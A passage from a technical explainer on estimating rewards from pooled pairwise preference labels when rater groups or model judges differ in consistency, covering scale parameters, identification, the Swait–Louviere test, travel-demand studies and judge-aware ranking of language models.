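where the sum runs over every combination of pair and group in the data. It differs from the ordinary pooled likelihood only in the factor λ_g. With G groups, this adds G − 1 unknowns, however many responses there are.

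The rewards still need a zero point and a unit. Setting one response's reward to 0 and one reference group's scale to 1, as in the example, provides both. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the rewards and the logarithms of the scales each to sum to zero, so the scales have a geometric mean of 1. In the example, this would give rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and scales of 2 and 0.5. These scales match the true ones only because 2 × 0.5 happens to equal 1. Using a reference group usually makes the scales easier to interpret. It also avoids a problem that arises when the logarithms must sum to zero and one group's scale is close to zero. That scale's logarithm is a large negative number, so the other scales have to grow to compensate.

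To keep the scales positive, one estimates α_g = log λ_g, which can take any value, and then computes λ_g = exp(α_g). Xu and colleagues fit the model as follows:

1. Start with rewards and log-scales that each sum to zero.
2. Compute every p_ijg and compare it with the observed share.
3. Move all the rewards and log-scales a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood. They use Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each parameter.
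4. Subtract the average reward from all the rewards and the average log-scale from all the log-scales.
5. Repeat until the values stop changing.

If the scales are known, finding the rewards is an ordinary logistic regression, whose likelihood has a single peak. If both are unknown, the model multiplies them together and the likelihood may have more than one peak, so it is sensible to fit from several starting points and check that the answers agree. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) alternate between updating the item scores and updating each user's accuracy level. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a statistical limit, which matches that of the best existing method for a single user.

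### Why consistent groups count for more

The derivatives of the likelihood show how much each label contributes. For a single label, let y be 1 if the rater chose i and 0 otherwise, and write z = λ_g(r_i − r_j) and p = σ(z). The label contributes y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The derivative of σ is p(1 − p), so the derivative of this contribution with respect to z is

y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p.

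By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to the reward and the log-scale are

∂ℓ/∂r_i = λ_g(y − p) and ∂ℓ/∂α_g = λ_g(r_i − r_j)(y − p).

The term y − p is the difference between the rater's choice and the model's prediction. A label pushes the reward up or down in proportion to this difference, multiplied by the group's scale. In the example, if a careful and a hasty rater differ from the model's prediction by the same amount, the careful rater's label has four times the effect.

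Differentiating again with respect to the reward gap and reversing the sign gives the information per label, λ_g²p(1 − p). When the scales are known, the inverse of the total information approximates the variance of the estimated gap. The next table gives this quantity for the two groups in the example.

| True reward gap | Careful group (scale 2) | Hasty group (scale 0.5) | Hasty labels worth one careful label |
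|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.026 | 0.05 |

When two responses are close in quality, a careful label gives up to 16 times as much information about the size of the gap as a hasty one, where 16 is the square of the ratio of the scales. This advantage shrinks as the gap widens, and beyond a gap of about 2.2 the hasty labels are more informative. At a gap of 4, careful raters choose the better response 99.97% of the time, so their labels barely help distinguish a gap of 4 from one of 5. Hasty raters still make enough mistakes at that gap for us to estimate its size. The careful labels remain more useful for deciding which response is better, because nearly all of them agree.

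If the rewards are known, each label provides z²p(1 − p) of information about the group's log-scale. This is zero when two responses have equal rewards, because raters then choose at random whatever their scale is. It is highest when the group picks the better response about 92% of the time. Comparisons chosen to measure a group's scale should therefore be fairly easy, but not so easy that everybody gets them right.

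A weight on the loss changes how much a label matters, whereas a scale also changes the reward gap that the label implies. In the example, keeping the ordinary likelihood and counting each careful label four times would raise the estimate for B from 1.11 to 1.58 and leave C at 1.00, since only the hasty group labelled C. This would widen B's mistaken lead over C. Discarding the hasty group's labels would be no better, because it would leave no comparisons involving C.

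### What the groups must have in common

Without group scales, the condition for estimating rewards is that a chain of compared pairs links any two responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives this condition, together with one linear constraint, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero.

When each group has its own scale, a connected graph is no longer enough to determine the rewards. Suppose the careful group labels only A against B and the hasty group only A against C. The three responses are still connected, and B still gets a reward of 2. But the hasty group's log-odds of 1 now imply only that its relative scale times C's reward equals 1. C's reward could be 4, above B's, with a relative scale of 0.25, or it could be 1, below B's, with a relative scale of 1. More labels on the same pairs would not determine which is correct.

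One pair that all the judges compare is enough to fix their relative scales, if its responses differ in reward. Xu and colleagues prove the general result for a design in which every judge may receive every pair and at least two items differ in reward. Suppose that two sets of rewards and scales, (r, λ) and (r̃, λ̃), predict identical probabilities. Then, for each judge k, every gap in r̃ equals the corresponding gap in r multiplied by λ_k/λ̃_k. Because all the judges share the same rewards, a single non-zero gap makes this factor the same for all of them. The two solutions can therefore differ only in their zero point and unit. The argument for the scales uses only the shared pair, so the other comparisons only need to connect the remaining items.

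Groups can also share a gap indirectly. If the careful group labels A against B and B against C, its labels imply a gap between A and C, and the hasty group can then label only A against C. This assumes that reward gaps add up, which isn't necessary when both groups label the same pair.

A second pair labeled by both groups makes it possible to check the model. The example has three unknowns (two rewards and one relative scale) and three observed shares, so the model would fit perfectly even if it were wrong. Suppose the careful group also labels A against C. Since C has a reward of 4, the group should choose it 98.2% of the time. If it chose C only 90% of the time, its log-odds would be 2.2, and this pair would imply a relative scale of 0.46 for the hasty group, not 0.25. Either the discrepancy is due to chance or the groups differ in more than scale, and a likelihood-ratio test can help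 distinguish the two.

A small overlap also leaves the scale uncertain. With 500 labels from each group on A against B, a 95% confidence interval for the relative scale in the example runs from about 0.17 to 0.37. Most of this uncertainty comes from the hasty group, since its log-odds are close to zero. If the hasty group also provides 1,000 labels on A against C, the interval for the reward of C runs from about 2.7 to 6.0. The order of B and C is much more certain than the reward of C, because the hasty group compared both with A and its scale affects both gaps equally.

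For language models, the dataset has to be designed to include the overlap. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so labels on different prompts have no responses in common. A reward model can still link them because it predicts rewards from the text, but the estimated scale then depends on how well its predictions generalize from one group's prompts to another's. Giving every group a common batch of comparisons would link the groups without relying on the reward model.

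### Real and hypothetical journeys

Travel researchers developed this method to combine data on what people do with data on what they say they would do. Records of real journeys show actual behavior, but slower routes are often cheaper, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and price. The records also don't cover services that don't exist yet. Researchers can vary time and price independently in hypothetical choices and include new services, but people may not act as they say they would.

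Ben-Akiva and Morikawa worked on a broader version of this problem, in which data sources have complementary faults. Railway ticket sales, for instance, show how many people travel but not who they are, while on-board surveys provide those details with considerable error. Bradley and Daly (1994) report in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* that Ben-Akiva and Morikawa applied a joint likelihood with relative scales in a 1990 paper. That paper used Dutch data on real journeys and two sets of hypothetical choices. Morikawa had already reported the results for these data in his 1989 doctoral thesis, *Incorporating stated preference data in travel demand analysis*.

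In these models, the reward of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes, such as travel time and cost. Data sources therefore overlap when they share weights, even if people compared different options. Bradley and Daly require at least two shared weights, whereas Biswas, Bhat and Pinjari, in *The use of pooled RP-SP choice data to simultaneously identify alternative attributes*, require at least one. One shared non-zero weight is enough to calculate the relative scale, which is the ratio of the weight's estimates from the two sources. A second gives another ratio, which should equal the first.

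In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the method to a route where travellers could choose between train, coach and car. The railway wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by running more trains with high-grade carriages. Existing travel patterns could not show this because those trains were always fully booked. The researchers therefore asked coach and car passengers how they would rank the three modes if more such trains ran or if the trains were faster.

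They combined 255 real choices with 434 hypothetical ones. Real choices had a scale of 1, and the estimated scale of the hypothetical choices was 1.33. This suggests that people were somewhat more consistent in the survey than in their actual travel, but the estimate was not statistically significantly different from 1. The scale was still useful because it converted the appeal of high-grade trains, which could be estimated only from the survey, into the units of the real choices. The model predicted that the additional trains would raise the railway's share of journeys by 3.9 percentage points.

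Morikawa and colleagues let the two sources differ in more than scale. They estimated separate constants for the general appeal of trains and coaches in each source, since these differed significantly, and used the constants from the real choices to make predictions. This resembles adding a group-specific bias term to the choice model. It keeps a general tendency to favour or reject a mode in the survey from distorting the estimated trade-off between time and cost.

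That trade-off may have differed as well. For business travellers, the value of an hour on the main part of the journey was about 1,500 yen based on the real choices and about 400 yen based on the hypothetical ones. A value of time is the ratio of two weights, so the scale cancels out and cannot explain the difference. The joint model gave 560 yen. Its estimates for travel time were imprecise, so chance could account for part of the difference. But with only three more parameters, the two separate models together had a log-likelihood about 7 units higher than the joint model's. In a likelihood-ratio test, a gap that large would normally be evidence against pooling. This comparison treats all the answers as independent, although many came from the same people.

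The paper also describes a way to estimate the scale with ordinary software. One first fits a model to the hypothetical choices alone and uses it to predict the reward of each real option. A second model, fitted to the real choices, includes this prediction as a variable, and the prediction's coefficient is the inverse of the hypothetical choices' scale. One can then rescale the attributes in the hypothetical data and fit both sets together. This method approaches the correct answer as the data grow, but it uses the data less efficiently than estimating everything at once, which Morikawa and colleagues wrote a special program to do.

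### The nested-logit device and its limits

Bradley and Daly found another way to use standard software. They relied on the nested logit model, which was designed for choices such as first deciding between car and public transport and then between bus and train. Each group of similar options is called a nest, and the model assigns it a parameter θ. The value of a nest in the upper choice is

θ log Σ exp(V_j),

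where the sum runs over the options in the nest and V_j is the reward of option j. If a nest contains only one option, this reduces to θV, and θ multiplies the reward exactly as a scale does. Bradley and Daly therefore put every option from one data source into a nest of its own and required all these nests to have the same θ. The options from the reference source kept a scale of 1. Software for nested logit models would then estimate the relative scale without modification, even though the nests had no behavioural meaning.

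Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, call this the nested-logit "trick". They object mainly to its assumption that all choices are independent. Someone who dislikes buses will avoid them in every hypothetical question and probably in real life too, so ten choices by one person contain less information than ten choices by different people. The trick also gives everyone the same weights for time and cost.

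They compared it with a model that let these weights vary from person to person and allowed for correlation among each person's choices. The data came from commuters in six Australian cities.

| | Nested-logit device | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −2,668 | −2,325 |
| Value of an hour in a car | $3.81 | $7.87 |
| Value of an hour on public transport | $5.85 | $4.77 |

The estimated value of car travel time more than doubled. None of the relative scales in the flexible model differed significantly from 1. Hensher and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the model captured differences between people directly. The flexible model changed several assumptions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

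The objection applies to any joint likelihood that treats labels as independent, including the one above, and not just to the nested-logit software. Morikawa and colleagues had acknowledged part of it, noting that if one person's choices are correlated, their joint estimator still approaches the right values but the usual standard errors are wrong. One rater often supplies dozens or hundreds of preference labels, so resampling whole raters instead of single labels would give more realistic standard errors. It would not correct the estimates if the raters have different tastes.

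### Fatigue as a change of scale

The groups in a pooled model can consist of the same people. Bradley and Daly used the method to test whether people choose less carefully as a survey goes on. In their study for the Dutch railways, 243 travellers made 2,929 choices between pairs of train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. Bradley and Daly treated all the first answers as one group, all the second answers as another, and so on, with the second answers as the reference group.

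| Position of the answer | Relative scale |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.39 |
| 2nd | 1 (reference) |
| 3rd | 1.22 |
| 5th | 0.74 |
| 8th | 0.69 |
| 10th | 0.63 |
| 12th | 0.37 |
| 15th or later | 0.24 |

The individual estimates are imprecise, but the downward trend is clear. To check that the method didn't create the trend, Bradley and Daly simulated travellers who never tired and analysed their answers the same way. None of those scales differed significantly from 1. Bradley and Daly recommend limiting an experiment of this kind to about ten comparisons.

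The scale for the first answer was high for a different reason. The first question tested understanding by offering one service that was clearly better than the other. Travellers answered it even more consistently than the differences in fare, time and comfort would predict. A group's estimated scale therefore depends partly on what it compares, and a scale measured on obvious pairs may not apply to difficult ones.

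Fatigue hardly affected the weights themselves. The value of an hour was 11.60 guilders with one scale and 11.56 with a scale for each position. Each traveller saw the pairs in a different random order, so answers given when tired were spread across the pairs. An even mix of groups would have given the same protection in the A–B–C example.

A study of about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm lacked that protection. They ranked nine possible services, and the analysis treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Later choices were much noisier, with scales as low as 0.2 times that of the first choice. Randomisation could not help, because the options left at the end were always those the commuter liked least. Avoiding a change of bus appeared about as valuable as a 20% shorter journey with one scale, but 2.3 times as valuable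 with separate scales. Separate weights for every rank fitted better still, so noise was not the only thing that changed between ranks.

### Scales for model judges

Xu and colleagues used group scales to rank language models. The judges are also language models, and each judge is its own group. The items are the models being evaluated, so each reward represents a model's average quality over many prompts.

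They first tested the method on simulated labels. They drew true rewards and scales at random, generated labels from them, and repeated this 500 times for each dataset size. With a scale for each judge, 95% confidence intervals contained the true reward about 95% of the time. With one scale for all judges, the intervals contained it less often, and coverage fell further as the number of labels grew, because the estimates converged to the wrong values while the intervals kept shrinking.

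The rewards in these simulations were wrong, but their order may have been right. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe rankings of this kind as more confidently wrong. Judges received pairs at random, so every pair had the same expected mix of judges, and in that case one-scale pooling recovers the right order if there are enough labels. More labels increase confidence in a wrong ranking only when pairs are assigned unevenly, as they were to the careful and hasty groups. Some of the lost coverage may also come from a difference in units, because the true rewards assume a geometric mean scale of 1, while the one-scale model sets every scale to 1.

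The most convincing result on real data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Ten model judges assessed such answers from 20 models, and Xu and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 with one scale for all judges and 0.996 with a scale for each judge. The separate scales also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

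In another test, they combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones. Separate scales raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The reference ranking came from fitting the same model with separate scales to the full dataset, which favours that method. Still, the two judges that Xu and colleagues had considered strong beforehand received the highest estimated scales, 3.5 and 2.9, while the lowest was 0.05.

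They also report that separate scales made the confidence intervals narrower. On Chatbot Arena, the average width fell from 0.278 to 0.264. But the distance between the best and worst models' scores also fell, from 1.93 to 1.31, so the intervals became wider relative to that distance. The same happened, to a smaller extent, on their own dataset of 45 models and 18 judges. The narrower intervals on real data are therefore not evidence of greater precision.

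In a further experiment with this larger dataset, adding judges could make the ranking less accurate when the total number of labels was small, because each judge then contributed fewer labels from which to estimate a scale. This problem is more severe when estimating a scale for each human rater. A second experiment kept the number of labels constant but concentrated them on fewer pairs of models. With the minimum number of pairs needed to connect all 45 models, the rank correlation with the full design was 0.61. With twice as many pairs it was 0.82, and beyond that it fluctuated between about 0.82 and 0.91. This experiment varied which models were compared, not which judges had pairs in common, so it doesn't show how much overlap between groups is enough.

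Each judge's scale was broadly similar across datasets, with exceptions. Llama 4 Scout's scale was 0.09 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and 0.80 on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with rated answers. Xu and colleagues also let each judge's scale vary with question length. Some judges became more consistent on longer questions and others became less consistent, but no model moved more than one place in the ranking.

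Xu and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of zero, which largely removes randomness from a language model's output, so the noise in these data differs from that of a human rater who might answer the same question differently on another day. A low scale therefore mostly reflects verdicts that vary from prompt to prompt in ways the overall ranking doesn't predict. A judge with consistent but unusual standards could receive a low scale for this reason.

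Conversely, judges that share a bias can receive high scales. The model assumes that judges err independently, and Xu and colleagues stress that a scale measures agreement with the estimated ranking, not correctness. If several judges favour the same irrelevant feature, they pull the ranking towards it and then appear reliable because they agree with the result. On UltraFeedback, four of the five highest scales among 20 judges belonged to models from one developer, Moonshot AI. These judges may be good, or they may have similar tastes, and we cannot tell which from the labels alone. Human groups trained by the same vendor could produce the same pattern.

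## Testing whether groups differ only in scale

A joint fit with a relative scale always produces an estimate of that scale, even when the groups want different things. In that case the estimated reward may match neither group's preferences. Pooling labels this way therefore requires checking that the groups differ only in scale.

The check is easiest to understand when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as how helpful and how cautious a response is. In a choice model fitted separately to each group, each estimated weight is the true weight multiplied by the group's scale. Groups that differ only in scale therefore have proportional estimated weights.

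| | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on caution | Chance of choosing a response that is 1 unit more helpful but 1.5 units less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | 62% |
| Group 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Group 3 | 1 | 2 | 12% |

Group 2 could be a noisier version of Group 1, with a relative scale of 0.5. Group 3 could not be a rescaled version of Group 1, because its weight on helpfulness is half of Group 1's and its weight on caution is twice Group 1's.

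With more features, we can plot one group's weights against another's. If the groups differ only in scale, the points lie on a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the relative scale. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, report that researchers who combine surveys with market data have used both these plots and formal tests.

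A bias in only one group also makes the groups' weights disproportionate. If length is one of the features and only one group favors long responses, the ratio of that group's weights to another group's will be different for length than for the other features. Comparing weights can therefore reveal both biases and preference differences, but it can't distinguish them.

### The Swait–Louviere test

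Estimated weights contain sampling error, so two groups' weights are never exactly proportional, even if the groups differ only in scale. Swait and Louviere (1993) published a test of whether the departure from proportionality is larger than chance would produce. *Applied MaxDiff* (Chrzan and Orme, 2019) describes the procedure, which requires four model fits. The example below uses invented log-likelihoods for two groups with 1,000 labels each and five features.

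| Fit | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 alone | 5 | −500 |
| Group 2 alone | 5 | −620 |
| Both groups, common weights and a relative scale | 6 | −1,122 |
| Both groups, common weights and equal scales | 5 | −1,140 |

The third fit multiplies the second group's features by a trial value of the relative scale and estimates the common weights by ordinary logistic regression. It repeats this with other values until the log-likelihood stops rising. This search may miss the best value because the joint likelihood may have more than one peak, although Chrzan and Orme say the search is certain to succeed. Starting with a grid of widely spaced values is safer.

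The first step tests whether the weights are proportional. The two separate fits have a combined log-likelihood of −1,120, 2 units higher than the joint fit with a relative scale. The test statistic is twice this difference, or 4. The separate fits have ten parameters and the joint fit has six, so if the true weights are proportional, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. It would then exceed 4 about 41% of the time, and the 5% cutoff is 9.5, so the test gives no reason to reject common preferences.

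The second step tests whether the scales are equal. Forcing them to be equal lowers the log-likelihood of the joint fit by 18, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 36. The 5% threshold for a difference of one parameter is 3.8. The groups clearly differ in scale, so a fit to their pooled labels should include a relative scale.

According to Chrzan and Orme, analysts originally compared the separate fits directly with the equal-scale fit. In the example, this comparison gives a statistic of 40 on five degrees of freedom, far above the threshold of 11.1. An analyst would probably conclude that the groups have different preferences, even though a difference in scale accounts for 36 of the 40.

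For G groups with K weights each, the separate fits have GK parameters and the joint fit has K + G − 1. The first step therefore has (G − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, which is K − 1 for two groups. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* describes such a test for three batches of questions that respondents answered one after another. The test allows the scale to differ between batches, as it might if people tire, and checks whether their preferences stay the same.

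Chrzan and Orme give K + 1 degrees of freedom for the first step with two groups, which would be six in the example instead of four. K + 1 is the number of parameters in the joint fit, but the degrees of freedom should be the number of parameters that the joint fit saves, which is K − 1. K + 1 can't be right, because any two positive weights are proportional when there is only one feature. The statistic is then always zero, so the test should have zero degrees of freedom, as K − 1 gives, and not two.

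The mistake makes pooling look justified too often. With six degrees of freedom, the threshold in the example rises from 9.5 to 12.6, so the test would wrongly pass a statistic of 11. It would then reject proportional weights about 1.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and would miss more real differences.

### Why the test stops when it rejects common preferences

If the first step rejects proportional weights, the analyst doesn't go on to the second. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared people in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The first step rejected proportional weights (χ² = 44.47, p < 0.01), so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and modelled the two countries separately. *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea* reports a similar result from comparing diagnosed patients with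 undiagnosed people at high risk. The test statistic exceeded 40.1, the threshold for 27 degrees of freedom, and the researchers decided against pooling.

If the two groups' weights are not proportional, their relative scale has no single value. In the earlier example, the weights on helpfulness and caution are (2, 1) for the first group and (1, 2) for the second. If we assume both groups value helpfulness equally, the second group's relative scale is 0.5. Its weights in the first group's units are then (2, 4), so it cares more about caution. If we instead assume both groups value caution equally, the relative scale is 2 and the weights become (0.5, 1), so the second group cares less about helpfulness. The predicted labels are the same under both assumptions, which is why, as Chrzan and Orme note, the test can never show that two groups differ in both preferences and scale.

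Researchers who want to estimate differences in both scale and weights must assume that the groups agree on something. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compared Scotland and Sweden, held the weights on one attribute, the purpose of the research, equal in the two countries. The researchers chose this attribute because its weights didn't differ significantly in a model without separate scales. This criterion is questionable because if two groups have similar weights on an attribute before any adjustment for scale, holding those weights equal pushes the estimated relative scale towards 1.

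The choice of units can also mislead readers of a single model. Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* to show that the reported weights change with arbitrary decisions about how to normalise the scale. Ratios of weights, such as the value of an hour of travel (the weight on time divided by the weight on price), avoid this problem. Preference labels have no price, but one can divide by the weight on helpfulness instead, if it isn't close to zero.

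### How the test can mislead

Helveston and colleagues studied the test using simulated purchases and survey answers, for which they knew the true preferences. They found that the test can miss errors that have the same direction and size in both sources.

Car sales illustrate how this could happen. Stylish cars tend to cost more, so if a model omits style, buyers appear less sensitive to price than they are. People may also worry less about price in a survey because they aren't spending money. The sales and survey data would then both understate the importance of price, their weights would agree, and the test would support pooling. Similarly, if two groups of raters both mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the test can show that they share a reward, but not that the reward includes this mistake.

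Helveston and colleagues also found that the test can wrongly reject pooling when one source contains many choices from only a few sets of options. Everyone who buys a new car in a given year chooses from much the same models, and each model has qualities that the data omit. Adding buyers doesn't average out the effects of these qualities, because the new buyers see the same cars. But the test treats every purchase as independent evidence, so the effect of an omitted quality can look like a difference in preferences.

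The same thing can happen when many raters label a few comparisons. Suppose two groups with identical preferences each label their own 20 comparisons, with 1,000 labels per comparison, and that qualities missing from the list of features typically shift a comparison's log-odds by 0.5, up or down. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, the omitted qualities shift each estimated weight by about 0.5/√20 = 0.11, however many raters there are. A standard error that treats the 20,000 labels as independent would be only about 0.015, so the two groups' weights would typically differ by several standard errors. Giving both groups the same comparisons largely solves this, because the omitted qualities then affect both sets of weights in the same way.

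Conversely, a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that groups agree. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) compared four versions of a survey that asked people to choose between means of transport. The versions differed in how the researchers constructed the questions and in whether names such as "bus" appeared as column headings or as one attribute among others. The estimated weights did not differ significantly between versions. But a second analysis estimated how much each person would pay for improvements, and found slightly higher amounts when the names were headings.

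### Very large samples

With enough labels, the test rejects the hypothesis of common preferences even if the difference is too small to matter. Suppose that separate weights improve the log-likelihood by 0.0001 per label, which is 1/90 of the 0.009 per label gained from a relative scale in the worked example. With 2,000 labels, this difference in preferences adds a negligible 0.4 to the test statistic on average. With 200,000 labels, it adds 40, and the test will almost certainly reject.

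One remedy is to raise the threshold as the sample grows. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires the statistic to exceed log n for each additional parameter, where n is the number of labels. For four parameters and 200,000 labels, the threshold is 49. The statistic would be about 44 on average, so BIC would usually favour common weights. With a million labels, however, the statistic would be about 204 and the threshold only 55. BIC only delays the rejection, since the groups do differ slightly. Reporting the size of the difference is more useful, for instance as the share of comparisons on which the two groups would favour different responses.

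### Reward models without a list of weights

A neural reward model may have billions of parameters, none of which corresponds to helpfulness or caution. The chi-squared thresholds don't apply to such a model because training usually stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum, and because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how closely the network can fit the labels.

One can test whether groups differ only in scale by training three models and comparing how well they predict each group's labels on prompts absent from the training data. The first model has one reward and one scale for all groups, the second has one reward and a scale for each group, and the third has a separate reward for each group. If the third model predicts clearly better than the second, the groups differ in more than scale.

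The comparison should use the log-likelihood of the held-out labels. Accuracy is unsuitable because a group's scale affects how confident the predictions are but not which response has the higher reward. A separate reward for a small group may predict poorly because there are too few labels to learn it from. If the common reward predicts better, this shows that pooling helps with the available data, but the groups may still have different preferences.

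A simpler check needs only the pooled reward model. For each group and type of comparison, such as code or medical advice, it estimates the slope of the log-odds of the group's choices against the predicted reward gap. This slope acts as a scale. If two groups differ only in scale, the ratio of their slopes should be the same for every type of comparison. A ratio of 0.5 on code and −0.3 on medical advice would indicate that the groups make opposing judgements about medical advice. Ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 are harder to interpret, because a group may know more about one subject than another.

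### Scale differences within a population

In the cases so far, the analyst knows which group each person belongs to. Economists have also tried to separate scale from preferences when people differ for unknown reasons, but they disagree about whether this is possible.

In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) analysed ten surveys on subjects including medical procedures, mobile phones and pizza delivery. They compared three models. The first was the mixed logit model, which usually draws each person's weights from a normal distribution. The second gives everyone the same weights but different scales. The third, their own generalized model, lets both vary.

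A model with varying scale was best in all ten datasets by BIC and by a similar criterion with a larger penalty for each parameter. The generalized model was best in seven and the scale-only model in three. By AIC, which has a smaller penalty, mixed logit was very slightly better in two datasets, both about charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues found that the generalized model better described people at the extremes, who either based nearly every choice on one attribute or chose almost at random. Varying scale accounted for much more of the improvement in the four datasets about medical decisions or mobile phones than in the other six. The researchers tentatively suggest that differences in scale matter more when the options are complex.

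In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose dispute this interpretation. Only the product of scale and weights can be estimated, so a person with estimated weights of (1, 0.5) may choose more randomly than someone with (2, 1) or may care half as much about both features. A mixed logit model already covers both possibilities if it allows the weights to be correlated, because a change in scale makes all the weights rise or fall together. Hess and Rose argue that the generalized model fits better because it gives the weights a more flexible distribution, so the better fit is not evidence that scale varies.

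Estimating separate amounts of variation for scale and weights doesn't show which of them actually varies. If only the scale appears to vary, the assumed distribution of the weights may have been too rigid to capture differences in the weights, which then show up as differences in scale. If only the weights appear to vary, the correlations between them may reflect differences in scale. Hess and Rose also criticise models with uncorrelated weights, which Fiebig and colleagues describe as very widely used. These models assume that everyone has the same scale, so they are likely to exaggerate how much people's relative preferences differ.

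The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish a noisier person from one whose weights are all proportionally smaller. Hess and Rose quote an observation by Scarpa and colleagues that if people differed only in scale, their weights would be perfectly correlated. A weaker correlation therefore means that relative preferences must differ. So the data can refute the claim that only scale varies, but can't establish how much of the common variation in the weights comes from noise.

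Hess and Rose exempt models in which the scale depends on something the researcher has observed, such as which instructions a rater received. The researcher can then estimate and compare each group's average weights without assuming how scale and preferences vary from person to person. But they warn that such a scale may absorb differences in preferences that the model leaves out.

Disagreement within a group can make its scale appear smaller. Suppose all raters in one group have log-odds of 2 for choosing A over B. In another group, half the raters have log-odds of 4 and the other half 0. The average is 2 in both groups, but the second group chooses A only 74% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. On this comparison, the second group appears to have a scale of 0.53 relative to the first.

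### A common ranking with room for disagreement

The Swait–Louviere test shows whether a common reward is adequate, but if it isn't, the test doesn't describe how the groups disagree. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a model that describes the disagreement. It extends Xu and colleagues' model, which gives each judge a scale. The judges in their real data include language models, but an instruction group could take the place of a judge.

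Let S be a table of rewards with a row for each judge and a column for each item. The model assumes that

S = γμᵀ + UVᵀ.

The vector μ holds the consensus reward of each item, and γ holds each judge's sensitivity to the consensus. V gives each item one or more additional scores, and U records how strongly each judge favours or dislikes items with high values of them. Nobody has to name these additional scores in advance, because the model estimates them from the labels. For judge k, the log-odds of choosing item i over item j are

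γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + U_k · (V_i − V_j).

Many combinations of γ, μ, U and V produce the same table S, so Yu and colleagues impose four conditions:

1. The consensus rewards sum to zero across the items, and so does each column of V. This fixes the zero point.
2. The sensitivities average 1 across the judges, and each column of U sums to zero. As a result, μ is the average of the judges' rewards.
3. Every column of V is orthogonal to μ, which means that multiplying the two item by item and adding up the products gives zero. The second term therefore can't contain any of the consensus.
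4. The columns of V have a fixed length and are orthogonal to one another. The columns of U are also orthogonal, and each direction of disagreement has a different strength, which puts them in a definite order.

These conditions determine everything except the signs of the columns of U and V, if the average rewards are not all zero. The main theory also requires each judge's comparisons to connect all the items, which is a stronger requirement than the overlap that a model with only group scales needs.

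A judge's sensitivity, γ_k = Σᵢ S_ki μ_i / Σᵢ μ_i², measures how strongly the judge's rewards follow the consensus. It isn't quite the same as the scale λ, which multiplies all of a group's reward gaps. A judge with negative sensitivity tends to oppose the consensus. The consensus depends on who is on the panel, and judges who choose more deterministically influence it more because their rewards are larger.

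Yu and colleagues illustrate the model with three answers to a programming task. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a subtle fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The judges are one coding expert and two generalists.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Adjustment for the expert | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's reward | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Adjustment for each generalist | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
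| Each generalist's reward | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert chooses A over B with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622, and each of the two generalists with probability σ(−1.75) = 0.148. If all three supply equally many labels, the pooled probability is 0.306, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranks the broken program above the working one. More labels make this ranking more certain. Separate scales don't correct the ranking, because a positive scale can't reverse anyone's preference between A and B.

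The new model's consensus also ranks B first, since two of the three judges prefer it. The model's advantage is that it shows the expert's disagreement separately. The labels don't show that the expert is right, so someone who wants a ranking of working programs still has to decide whose judgement to use.

### Choosing between the models

Without the disagreement term, the model of Yu and colleagues reduces to one common reward with a sensitivity for each judge. If the sensitivities are also equal, it reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Yu and colleagues recommend first using BIC or held-out labels to decide whether the disagreement term is necessary, and only then checking whether the sensitivities are equal. The Swait–Louviere test follows the same order.

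With two groups, the full model is equivalent to fitting the groups separately, because a single direction of disagreement can reproduce any two sets of rewards. For N items, Yu and colleagues' formula gives N − 2 additional parameters for this direction. Each group has K = N − 1 free rewards, so this number equals the K − 1 degrees of freedom counted above.

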